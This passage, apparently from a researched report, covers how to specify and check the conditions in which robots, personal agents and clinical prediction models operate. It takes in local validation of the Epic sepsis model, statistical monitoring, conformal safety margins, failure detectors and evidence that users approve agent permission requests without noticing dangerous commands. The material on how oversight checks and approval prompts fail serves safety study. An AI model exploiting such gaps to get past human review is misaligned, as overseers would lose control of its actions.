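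Lee also objects to setting any conditions for the home. He argues that children, pets, clutter and tight spaces are normal there, and that a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms isn't really a domestic robot. This is a good argument against requiring a tidy house, but a weaker one against a few conditions on things that rarely change. People already accept that a washing machine needs a drain, and a robot that stays off one bad staircase can still do the laundry on the ground floor.

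Choosing those conditions would involve more than engineering. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Building codes have a similar problem. California YIMBY, a pro-housing campaign group, says a side agreement guarantees home builders four of the eleven seats on the International Code Council's residential panels. It adds that code officials risk their careers over safety lapses but not over higher costs. Robot makers might press for loose conditions so they can sell to more homes, while inspectors might press for strict ones to avoid blame for falls.

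### Inspecting a million homes

A code for the robot that carries laundry could require an independent laboratory to test it on many staircases, including cluttered winding ones, before listing it, and to publish the conditions that a home must meet. Before anyone used the robot upstairs, an installer would measure the steps and the lighting. The robot would then climb each flight with and without a load, and again with a pair of shoes on the wide side of the steps. If it moved toward the narrow side instead of stopping, the stairs would fail, and the installer would mark them as off limits. A hospital can similarly test a deterioration alert on its own data.

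This arrangement avoids one weakness of building codes, which exempt old houses from modern rules about stairs. The robot is new, so its maker can refuse to enable it on any staircase that fails.

Homes change after the installer leaves, so the code would have to specify which changes matter, just as building departments treat altering a load-bearing wall differently from painting one.

| Change in the home or robot | Possible response |
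|---|---|
| Shoes on the stairs | No inspection, since the robot has to cope |
| New stair carpet or a child gate | The robot repeats the stair test while the owner watches |
| An update that changes how the robot walks | The maker retests on sample staircases, then each robot repeats its own test |
| A move to another house | A full new inspection |

The number of inspectors is manageable if visits are rare. An inspector who visits five homes a day, 220 days a year, would cover 1,100 homes, so visiting a million homes once a year would take 909 inspectors. If each inspector costs $150,000 a year including travel, a visit costs about $136, less than 1% of the $20,000 price of 1X's NEO.

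Those inputs are all assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If an inspector visits three homes a day, the million homes need about 1,500 inspectors, and if each home also needs three visits a year, they need about 4,500. For now, few inspectors would be needed. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids for 2025. Six or seven inspectors could have visited them all, even if each robot had gone to a different home.

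The robot could do much of the inspecting itself. It already has cameras and builds a map of the house, so it could measure each step, compare the results with the listed conditions, and repeat the check every night. This would catch changes like the new carpet at almost no cost. But a camera that misses a glass door while the robot is working would probably miss it during an inspection too. The maker would also be assessing its own product, and Grenfell showed the danger of relying on manufacturers' evidence.

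Human inspectors could check the robots' inspections in a random sample of homes. If they visited 3,000 of the million homes and found no hazard that a robot had missed, the maker could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of homes had a missed hazard, assuming the inspectors overlooked nothing. Three inspectors could make those visits in a year. If they found missed hazards, the maker would learn which hazards its robots miss and could send people to the homes most likely to have them.

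### Connectors and permissions for agents

The user of a personal agent may add tools, permissions and instructions every day. Can anyone specify and inspect an environment that changes this often?

Human inspectors clearly can't check every change. If ten million users each made one change a week, and a reviewer could check 100 changes a day for 220 days a year, the job would take about 24,000 reviewers. Software would have to do nearly all the checking, when the user makes the change, and that is possible only if most changes come in standard forms.

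Permissions are the easiest part to standardize. If a user has ten accounts and can set each to no access, read-only or full access, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. A company that offers five standard profiles, ranging from read-only access to permission to spend up to a fixed amount, can test all five thoroughly. Some users will want something in between, which they could get through the equivalent of a waiver, with a warning that nobody has tested their combination.

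Connectors, the software that links an agent to a service such as email or a bank, could carry a listing like an electrical panel's. A laboratory might check that a payment connector enforces its spending limit and records every transaction. But listing each connector separately would not have prevented the double payment to the builder. The email, calendar and payment connectors could all have worked perfectly while the agent was still unable to see the husband's bank account.

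A stricter listing might have prevented it. If the standard had required payment connectors to check the payee's billing system for whether an invoice was still unpaid, the check would have found the husband's payment in the builder's records, and the agent would not have needed any information about the household's accounts. A fuse similarly protects the wiring whichever appliance is faulty. However, the check only works if the builder has a billing system that can respond to it, and many small firms don't.

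Instructions are the hardest part because users write them in ordinary language. Software could turn "pay the builder's invoices without asking" into a form with a payee, a spending limit and an end date, and show it to the user for approval. If the permission had ended with the building work, the agent would have had to ask before paying the corrected invoice in autumn. Nobody has a form for vaguer instructions such as "keep the builder happy".

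## Local validation in hospitals and clinics

*Local validation* measures how a system performs on the data and workflow of the site where staff will use it. A hospital can validate a prediction model on site by comparing its predictions with patients' records, which often show within days which predictions were right.

The usual process for testing a clinical model has three other stages. In *internal validation*, researchers test the model on patients from the population that supplied the training data, often using records held back from training. *External validation* uses patients from another hospital or a later period. An *impact study* then measures whether the model is useful in practice. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) write that impact studies are rare, so external validation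 becomes the final test by default. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the research, found external or multicenter validation in only 5.5% of its core records and randomized evaluation in 5.8%.

Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterward. They say researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, while companies sell the model to hospitals very different from those that supplied the data. Many models rely on information about how a hospital delivers care as well as on the patient's biology. They argue that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need an explanation. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which researchers can't learn from an outside dataset.

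Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, but they want more external validation. The difference matters most for small sites, which may have too few events to learn much from their own records.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all. The first is that patients differ. They cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median c-statistic (a measure of ranking ability) fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank.

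The second reason is that measurements differ. In one of their examples, a neural network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and health, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model, the urgency of the order and other details of hospital routine, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had apparently learned much about how the hospital handled people with suspected fractures. A model trained on less accurate measurements can also perform worse when the measurements improve.

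Finally, patients and measurements change over time. Models of kidney injury built from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals still ranked patients by risk about as well in 2012. But they increasingly overestimated the risk as the actual rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

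### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example is a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on their own hospital's patients and found 0.63.

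According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the test covered 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when clinicians intervened. A model trained this way can score well by flagging patients doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores made after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition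 was imprecise and of little clinical use.

Tests elsewhere gave similar results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found 11 sets of results for the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with c-statistics from 0.54 to 0.72, averaging 0.65. Nine of the 11 came from a single study of nine hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model in that study did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

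Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, where the older model's c-statistics ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The sites still differed considerably:

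| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row affects how many cases count as missed. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. The model couldn't have given a dependable warning for these patients, so a hospital might reasonably count them as missed. The share of cases caught at Michigan would then fall from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory to about 54%. How quickly a hospital's laboratory returns a blood count is part of the model's environment.

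All four systems had trained the model on local data, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from that training. Large differences between sites remained after local training.

Some of those differences reflect the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. The model's c-statistic was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Including many patients who are plainly at low risk raises the c-statistic, so a clinic with only inpatients should look for results from inpatients.

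The model's measured performance also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under three standard definitions, the same 198,494 visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases, and the same scores had c-statistics of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report quite different results for a model that works equally well in both.

### Neighboring hospitals

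Even nearby hospitals can treat different kinds of patients. *Sharing reliable information worldwide* (Pennestrì, Cabitza and colleagues, 2025) considers two hospitals within 20 kilometers of each other. One has entire wards for severe COVID-19, while the other specializes in orthopedic surgery and sees COVID-19 mainly as a second diagnosis. The paper warns that a model trained on patients from one could mislead doctors at the other. It is a position paper with no new patient data, so it explains how such a failure could happen but doesn't measure how large it would be.

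For their 20-kilometer example, they cite Campagner, Carobene and Cabitza (2021), *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection*. That study tested six models at two hospitals in northern Italy. The test data included 163 people with COVID-19 at one hospital and 104 at the other. If a model caught about 80% of cases, samples of that size could reliably reveal a difference between the hospitals only if it was roughly 15 percentage points or more.

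In *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, Safdari, Keshav and colleagues (2025) tested how well models for detecting COVID-19 from routine blood tests performed across countries. A model trained and tested on Brazilian patients had a c-statistic of 0.86, but models trained on Italian patients reached only 0.69 in Brazil and 0.65 on data from Western Europe.

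Better evidence about related hospitals comes from Epic's Deterioration Index, a commercial product similar to the twelve-bed clinic's alert. Patel and colleagues list results for seven hospitals under Yale New Haven, with c-statistics from 0.72 to 0.85. The average across all 15 sets of results in their review was 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own figures imply. Epic had described the average correctly, but the index performed worse than that at hospitals at the bottom of the range.

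### From silent running to withdrawal

Youssef and colleagues suggest first testing a model on a site's historical records, which can quickly rule out a bad one. But old records can make data seem to have been available earlier than they were. If the twelve-bed clinic's test timestamps each breathing rate with when the nurse took it, the two o'clock reading will seem to have reached the alert at two, although nobody typed it in until seven.

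The next step is a *silent trial*, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output. In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, the sepsis model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months, and the software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. At the clinic, a silent trial would record the data the alert had at two o'clock, and anyone who compared the alert's log with the paper chart would see the five-hour delay.

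The site then compares the scores with what happened to its patients. It has to define the outcome first, because otherwise it could pick the most flattering definition afterwards. It also has to check that its software applies the definition correctly, as Dutta and colleagues did by reviewing 35 patient records. Another useful check is to count only warnings that arrived before staff started to act. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the c-statistic fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

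A site may need a different threshold because of these results. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of using 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A site can also retrain the model. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared three approaches at four hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service: using a ready-made COVID-19 model unchanged, moving its threshold, and retraining it on local data. They judged all three clinically effective. Moving a threshold changes only one number, so it needs much less data than retraining. In either case, the site should test the adjusted model on patients it didn't use for the adjustment.

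A silent trial can't show how staff will respond, so the site next turns the alerts on in one ward. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 sepsis alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. If nurses start to ignore them, a model that did well in the silent trial may not help any patients. At this stage, the site can run a small impact study by randomly choosing which wards get the alerts first and comparing their patients with those in the other wards.

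Repeated checks become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. Suppose ten patients would deteriorate without help and the alert flags eight. Staff treat four of the eight early enough to prevent deterioration. The records now show six deteriorations, of which the alert caught four, so it seems to catch 67% instead of 80%. The four alerts that led to early treatment also look like false alarms. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert can instead look more accurate than it is, because it may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of a case. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small.

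Checks should follow a schedule, and any change to the monitors, the laboratory or the model should trigger an extra check. Dutta and colleagues looked for deterioration week by week and found none over five and a half months, but that is short compared with the nine years over which the kidney models drifted.

The site should decide before launch what would make it switch the model off, because once staff are used to an alert, its supporters can find excuses for almost any month of poor results. The criteria might include a minimum share of cases caught, a maximum number of alerts per shift, and a limit on the age of the data. The site also needs a fallback for when the model is off, since patient care can come to depend on it. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions of the sepsis model silently because the hospitals already relied on one of them for care.

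### Monitoring with few confirmed outcomes

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) object that hospitals mostly check models by hand, at irregular intervals, after someone notices a problem. They propose formal statistical tests that compare data from before and after launch. The paper covers predictive models and excludes generative ones such as chatbots.

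One group of tests checks for changes in the data, with the null hypothesis that patients' data before and after launch come from the same distribution. Testing the model's inputs doesn't require knowing which patients became ill, so it can start immediately. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and the link between symptoms and illness can change while the inputs look the same.

The second group asks whether performance has fallen. Let M₀ be the model's performance before launch, M₁ its performance afterwards, and τ the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate. The hypotheses are

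H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The test raises an alarm only if the measured fall exceeds the tolerance τ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The hospital directly sets the risk of a *type I error*, an alarm when the true fall is within the tolerance, and might choose 5%. It limits the risk of a *type II error*, missing a real decline, by collecting enough data.

Detecting a decline in a model's performance after launch may require many cases. For example, if a model caught 80% of 500 cases before launch, the hospital will tolerate a fall of five percentage points, and the true rate drops to 70%, a test on the next 500 cases has only about a 60% chance of raising an alarm. Testing more often increases the risk of false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. Dolin and colleagues point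 to methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous tests.

Performance tests need *labels*, meaning confirmed outcomes, which can take an expert hours of chart review. The paper suggests two ways to manage with fewer. A hospital can use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, though the link between the substitute and the real outcome may weaken over time. It can also choose which charts to review, for instance those on which several models disagree, instead of picking them at random. Ordinary tests rely on random selection, so the paper cites tests designed to keep the false alarm rate valid when the hospital selects charts this way.

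Average performance can also hide a decline in one group of patients. To find such a decline, Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions has changed across types of patient. The test could detect a shift in errors from younger to older patients even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

### Ten events a year

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year and ten of them (1%) deteriorate. If the clinic's alert catches eight of the ten, the alert's measured *sensitivity* (the share of cases caught) is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The alert might miss more than half of deteriorating patients or very few.

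Better chart review won't help much, because the clinic has too few events as well as too few labels. It would need about 61 events, or six years of patients, to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 events. Collecting that many would take this clinic 10 to 20 years, and it would probably have replaced the alert by then.

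Dolin and colleagues also describe a test of whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, which a clinic could use to decide whether to withdraw an alert. Suppose the minimum is a sensitivity of 80% and the clinic accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ten events, it would withdraw the alert only if the alert caught five or fewer. If the true sensitivity had dropped to 60%, the clinic would have a 63% chance of keeping the alert for another year.

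The clinic could instead keep the alert only if the data show that its sensitivity is above 60%. The alert would then have to catch at least nine of the ten events. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail that test in 62% of years. Neither rule is much use, so the clinic can't sensibly decide from its own events alone.

The clinic can learn about false alarms and data delays quickly. If the alert wrongly flags 5% of the 990 patients who don't deteriorate, the clinic will see about 50 false alarms a year and can measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Delays are even easier to detect. Suppose the clinic normally enters readings promptly for 95% of patients. If that share fell to 80%, one month of data from 83 patients would almost certainly reveal the change. A three-month silent trial would probably include only two or three deteriorations, but it is still worthwhile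 for measuring false alarms and detecting delays.

Real small hospitals face a milder version of the problem. Dutta and colleagues studied 11,215 visits to Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. They counted 102 sepsis cases under the broadest definition, but only 19 under the narrowest.

### Help for small sites

Small sites could object that they have too few outcome events and too few staff for recurring local validation. Wong and colleagues had researchers at universities and large health systems to define outcomes, extract records and run the analysis, while a twelve-bed clinic may not employ a data analyst. If every site had to complete a full local study before using a model, small clinics would have to ignore the rule or go without the model.

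One response is to set up shared *assurance laboratories*, independent organizations that would test models for many sites. None of the hospital studies described above came from such a laboratory. The closest arrangement is at Mass General Brigham, where one team tested the model for nine hospitals that use the same record system, including the two small ones. An independent clinic has no parent organization to do this testing. If a laboratory tested the model on its own collection of records, that would also be external validation, with the weaknesses that Youssef and colleagues describe. The laboratory would need the clinic's data to find the late entries.

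Pooled registries would collect results from many sites. Twenty similar clinics with ten events a year each would together have 200, enough to measure an average sensitivity of 80% to within about six percentage points. Partial pooling could then improve the estimate for each clinic. The Epic models are far from having a public registry of this kind. For their review, Patel and colleagues had to assemble figures from 22 published studies, and they got separate results for nine hospitals by writing to one study's researchers.

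In *federated evaluation*, each site runs the same analysis on its own data and shares only the results, so patients' records don't have to be moved. Wong and colleagues have already used this method at four large health systems. A small clinic would need someone to install the analysis and match its data fields to the standard ones, though a vendor could do much of that once for all clinics that use the same software.

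Vendor support is the most widely available of the four. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, which comes with a procedure for local training. Large groups probably account for many of those hospitals, since the average is nearly eight per organization. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 visits. The clinic with 1,000 patients a year would take 250 years to accumulate that many. Youssef and colleagues say even small amounts of local data can help, but fine adjustments based on ten events could easily make a model worse.

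Vendors also have an interest in the result of validation. Patel and colleagues found that three of Epic's models performed worse in independent tests than the company had reported. Developers and the organizations that adopt their systems could divide the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposes this for generative AI. The developer would track the system's stability, while the adopting organization would check safety in its own workflow. The paper acknowledges that organizations' separate stores of data may limit this monitoring.

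The twelve-bed clinic could sensibly rely on a pooled study of small clinics, including some that chart on paper, to estimate sensitivity. This kind of external validation would give the clinic more information about missed patients than its own ten events could, so Youssef and colleagues go too far in wanting to replace it. The clinic itself would check how old the readings are when they reach the alert, how many alarms each shift gets, and whether anyone responds, none of which an outsider can easily see. These checks don't require a data analyst. If one reading in ten arrives more than an hour late, a nurse who traces 30 readings from different days and shifts has a 96% chance of finding at least one late reading.

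## Limits on what a system may do in unfamiliar conditions

Spot checks can show a clinic how often data reach the alert late, but they won't help a patient whose readings are late this afternoon. The alert's own software could help by checking how old the readings are. If the latest breathing rate is more than an hour old, the software can display "no current score" instead of a reassuring number, and the nurses will know to check the patient themselves.

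Declining to answer in this way is called *abstention*. A system that recognizes untested conditions can also slow down, ask a person, work with fewer permissions, or stop. All of these responses take time or attention, and people will switch off a system that does any of them too often.

### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

The simplest detectors are rules about the operating conditions, such as a maximum age for a reading or a minimum depth for a step. They are easy to write and test, but they cover only the conditions the maker thought of.

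Other detectors learn from data, and some of them raise an alarm when the current situation differs too much from the training data. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for robots, argues that treating every unfamiliar scene as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 worked in three homes that were new to it, and a detector of this kind might have stopped it in all three.

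The SAFE detector learns from the robot model's internal calculations during successful and failed attempts. Its score rises when the current attempt starts to resemble the failures. In simulation, one version ranked failures above successes almost as well on new tasks as on those it had trained on (average c-statistic of 0.78 versus 0.81).

That measure counts an alarm even if it comes after the robot has dropped the plate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms raised by the time the mistake becomes apparent. It averages the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random guessing would score about 20%.

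| Test of Podolinsky and colleagues' detector | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar elements in new combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| Simulation, a new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot, a new task | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The first row is the closest match to the fall on the cluttered winding stairs. On new combinations, the detector lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. On the real robot, it was only slightly better than guessing. An older method, which checks whether each moment looks more like past failures or past successes, scored 71.2% on familiar skills and 15.9% on new ones. Distribution shift affects detectors too, so they are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the maker most needs them.

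None of these detectors would have prevented the double payment to the builder, because nothing the agent could see looked unusual. A rule could have helped, such as one requiring the agent to ask before paying a corrected invoice for a finished job.

### A safety margin for a new home

*Conformal prediction* is a method for turning past errors into a threshold, and it makes few assumptions about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a maker visits n homes and compares the robot's measurement of every step with a tape measure. Each home's error score is the robot's largest overestimate there, in millimeters. If the maker will accept a probability α that the margin is too small in a new home, it sets the margin at the k-th smallest score, where

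k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 homes and an α of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 27.9, so the margin is the 28th smallest score. If that score is 12 mm and the robot needs 150 mm of step, it should use only steps that it measures as at least 162 mm deep.

If the new home is comparable to the other 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 28 is 28/31, or just over 90%.

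The same reasoning limits what the maker can promise with data from 30 homes. Using the largest of the 30 scores as the margin supports a promise of 30/31, or about 97%. Any higher promise would require the 31st smallest of 30 scores, which doesn't exist, so the formula gives an infinite margin and the robot has to stay off all stairs. Promising 99% takes at least 99 homes, and promising 99.99% takes at least 9,999.

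Even the 97% is an average over all the samples of 30 homes that the maker might have drawn. The maker could happen to draw 30 easy homes and set the margin too low. There is a 5% chance that more than 9.5% of all homes would score higher than the largest score in the sample. This is the same bound as after testing 30 homes without a failure.

The method can be very useful when there is plenty of data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies it to predicting where a person near a robot will move. On recorded human movements, the person ended up outside the predicted region 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with 68 when the researchers assumed that errors followed a bell curve. The predicted regions also had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a standard safety formula, so a robot could keep working closer to people.

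### A promise about the average home

The guarantee holds on average over homes, and may fail badly for some kinds of home. If one home in ten has winding stairs, a 90% guarantee could hold even if the margin were too small in all of those homes, as long as it was large enough in the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

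Buyers would prefer a *conditional* guarantee, one that holds for homes like theirs. Earlier work proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give such a guarantee for every possible set of features unless its prediction ranges are infinitely wide. When features such as step depth and lighting vary continuously, no tested home exactly matches the new one, so the data can't rule out a jump in errors at the new home's exact combination of features.

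Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani asked whether a method could make a weaker promise, that coverage holds in every group making up at least a share δ of the population. They proved that no method can do much better than the crude solution of running the ordinary method with αδ in place of α. To promise 95% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of homes, the maker would have to aim for 99.5% overall. That takes at least 199 homes, and the margin would probably be so wide that the robot refused many safe staircases.

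The maker can do better if it names the groups in advance. With 19 homes that have winding stairs, it can calculate a separate margin for that group and promise 95% on average within it. It still can't promise 95% for winding stairs with shoes on them unless it treats those as a group too. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, which relax the guarantee or add assumptions about the errors.

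Steps in the same house tend to have similar errors, so they can't be treated as separate tests. Counting them separately would give the maker 420 errors from 30 homes with 14 steps each, which would seem to support a promise of 420/421, or 99.8%. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapted the method to such grouped data. With K homes, each home gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its measurements. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which stands in for the new home. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Because 30 homes account for only 30/31 of the weight, the limit is still about 97%, however many steps the maker measures. The promise is weaker than one based on each home's worst error, because it covers only one step chosen at random in the new home.

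A few measurements in the new home can help. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use some of them to adjust the predictions for that home and the rest to help set the threshold. If an installer measured six steps with a tape, three could correct the robot's readings in that house and the other three could join the data from the other homes. In the example with 14 steps per home, this raises the limit only slightly, from 96.8% to about 97.6%. The larger benefit is a narrower margin, which is possible if the robot's errors in that house are consistent. The guarantee is still an average over homes. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, also used limited data from a new environment to make their predictions more precise.

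All these guarantees require the new home to be comparable to the tested ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues set alarm thresholds with an ordinary conformal method, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Their own method sets targets for both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both. It gave none in four to seven of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks stayed within its target 40–86% of the time. That is much better, though 14 runs are too few for precise rates.

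### A million false alarms a day

When unfamiliar conditions are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms can be nearly all false. Suppose all the copies of a personal agent together take 100 million actions a day, and one in 10,000 falls outside the conditions its maker tested. A detector that flags 95% of those actions and 1% of the ordinary ones would raise about 9,500 correct alarms and 1 million false ones each day.

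| | Outside tested conditions | Within tested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,900 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 98,990,100 |

The detector catches 9,500 unfamiliar actions and misses 500, but it also raises about a million false alarms. Only 0.94% of its alarms are correct. In general, by Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

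where π is the share of actions outside tested conditions, T is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, F matters far more than T. Even perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%. To make half of them correct, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

Podolinsky and colleagues used the same rule to calculate that at least 58–71% of their robot alarms would be correct, depending on the false-alarm target. Those figures are high because the robots failed often in the tests. If a robot failed in 1% of its tasks, and a detector caught 80% of the failures but also raised alarms on 20% of the successful tasks, about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

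If the 100 million actions came from ten million users, each user would get a false alarm about every ten days but a correct one only about every three years, after roughly a hundred false ones. By then, few users would still be reading the alarms carefully.

Whether the alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm they prevent. If each interruption costs the user ten cents' worth of time, the alarms are worthwhile when a correct one prevents at least $11 of harm on average. But most unfamiliar actions would cause no harm even without an alarm. If only one in ten would be harmful, those harmful actions would have to cause at least $106 of harm each, on average, for the alarms to be worthwhile.

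An automatic second check could cost much less than a human one. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 9,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so nearly half of those alarms would be correct. But the two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, especially if both relied on the same model.

### Whether people read the prompts

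The usual safeguard for a software agent is to ask the user before it does something risky. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them.

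Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, and it didn't report how often the check blocked safe commands.

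People did better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny an agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the dangerous commands. The players were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use. The two groups differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that people stop looking for things they rarely see.

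If users of the personal agent were as inattentive as those testers, they would stop only about 1,300 of the 10,000 unfamiliar actions each day, even though the detector flagged 9,500 of them. Asking users less often should help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to engage with larger decisions, though some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety.

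A maker could have its agent ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and permanent deletions. If the agent takes ten actions a day and one in 50 is hard to undo, the user would see roughly one request every five days. The wording of the request also matters. A request to approve the builder's corrected invoice would probably have got a quick yes. The user might have stopped to think if the agent had mentioned that the job was already finished and that it could see only one of the household's bank accounts.

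Agents can also decide for themselves when to ask questions, but how often they ask varies by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, using 100 sessions for each model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three.

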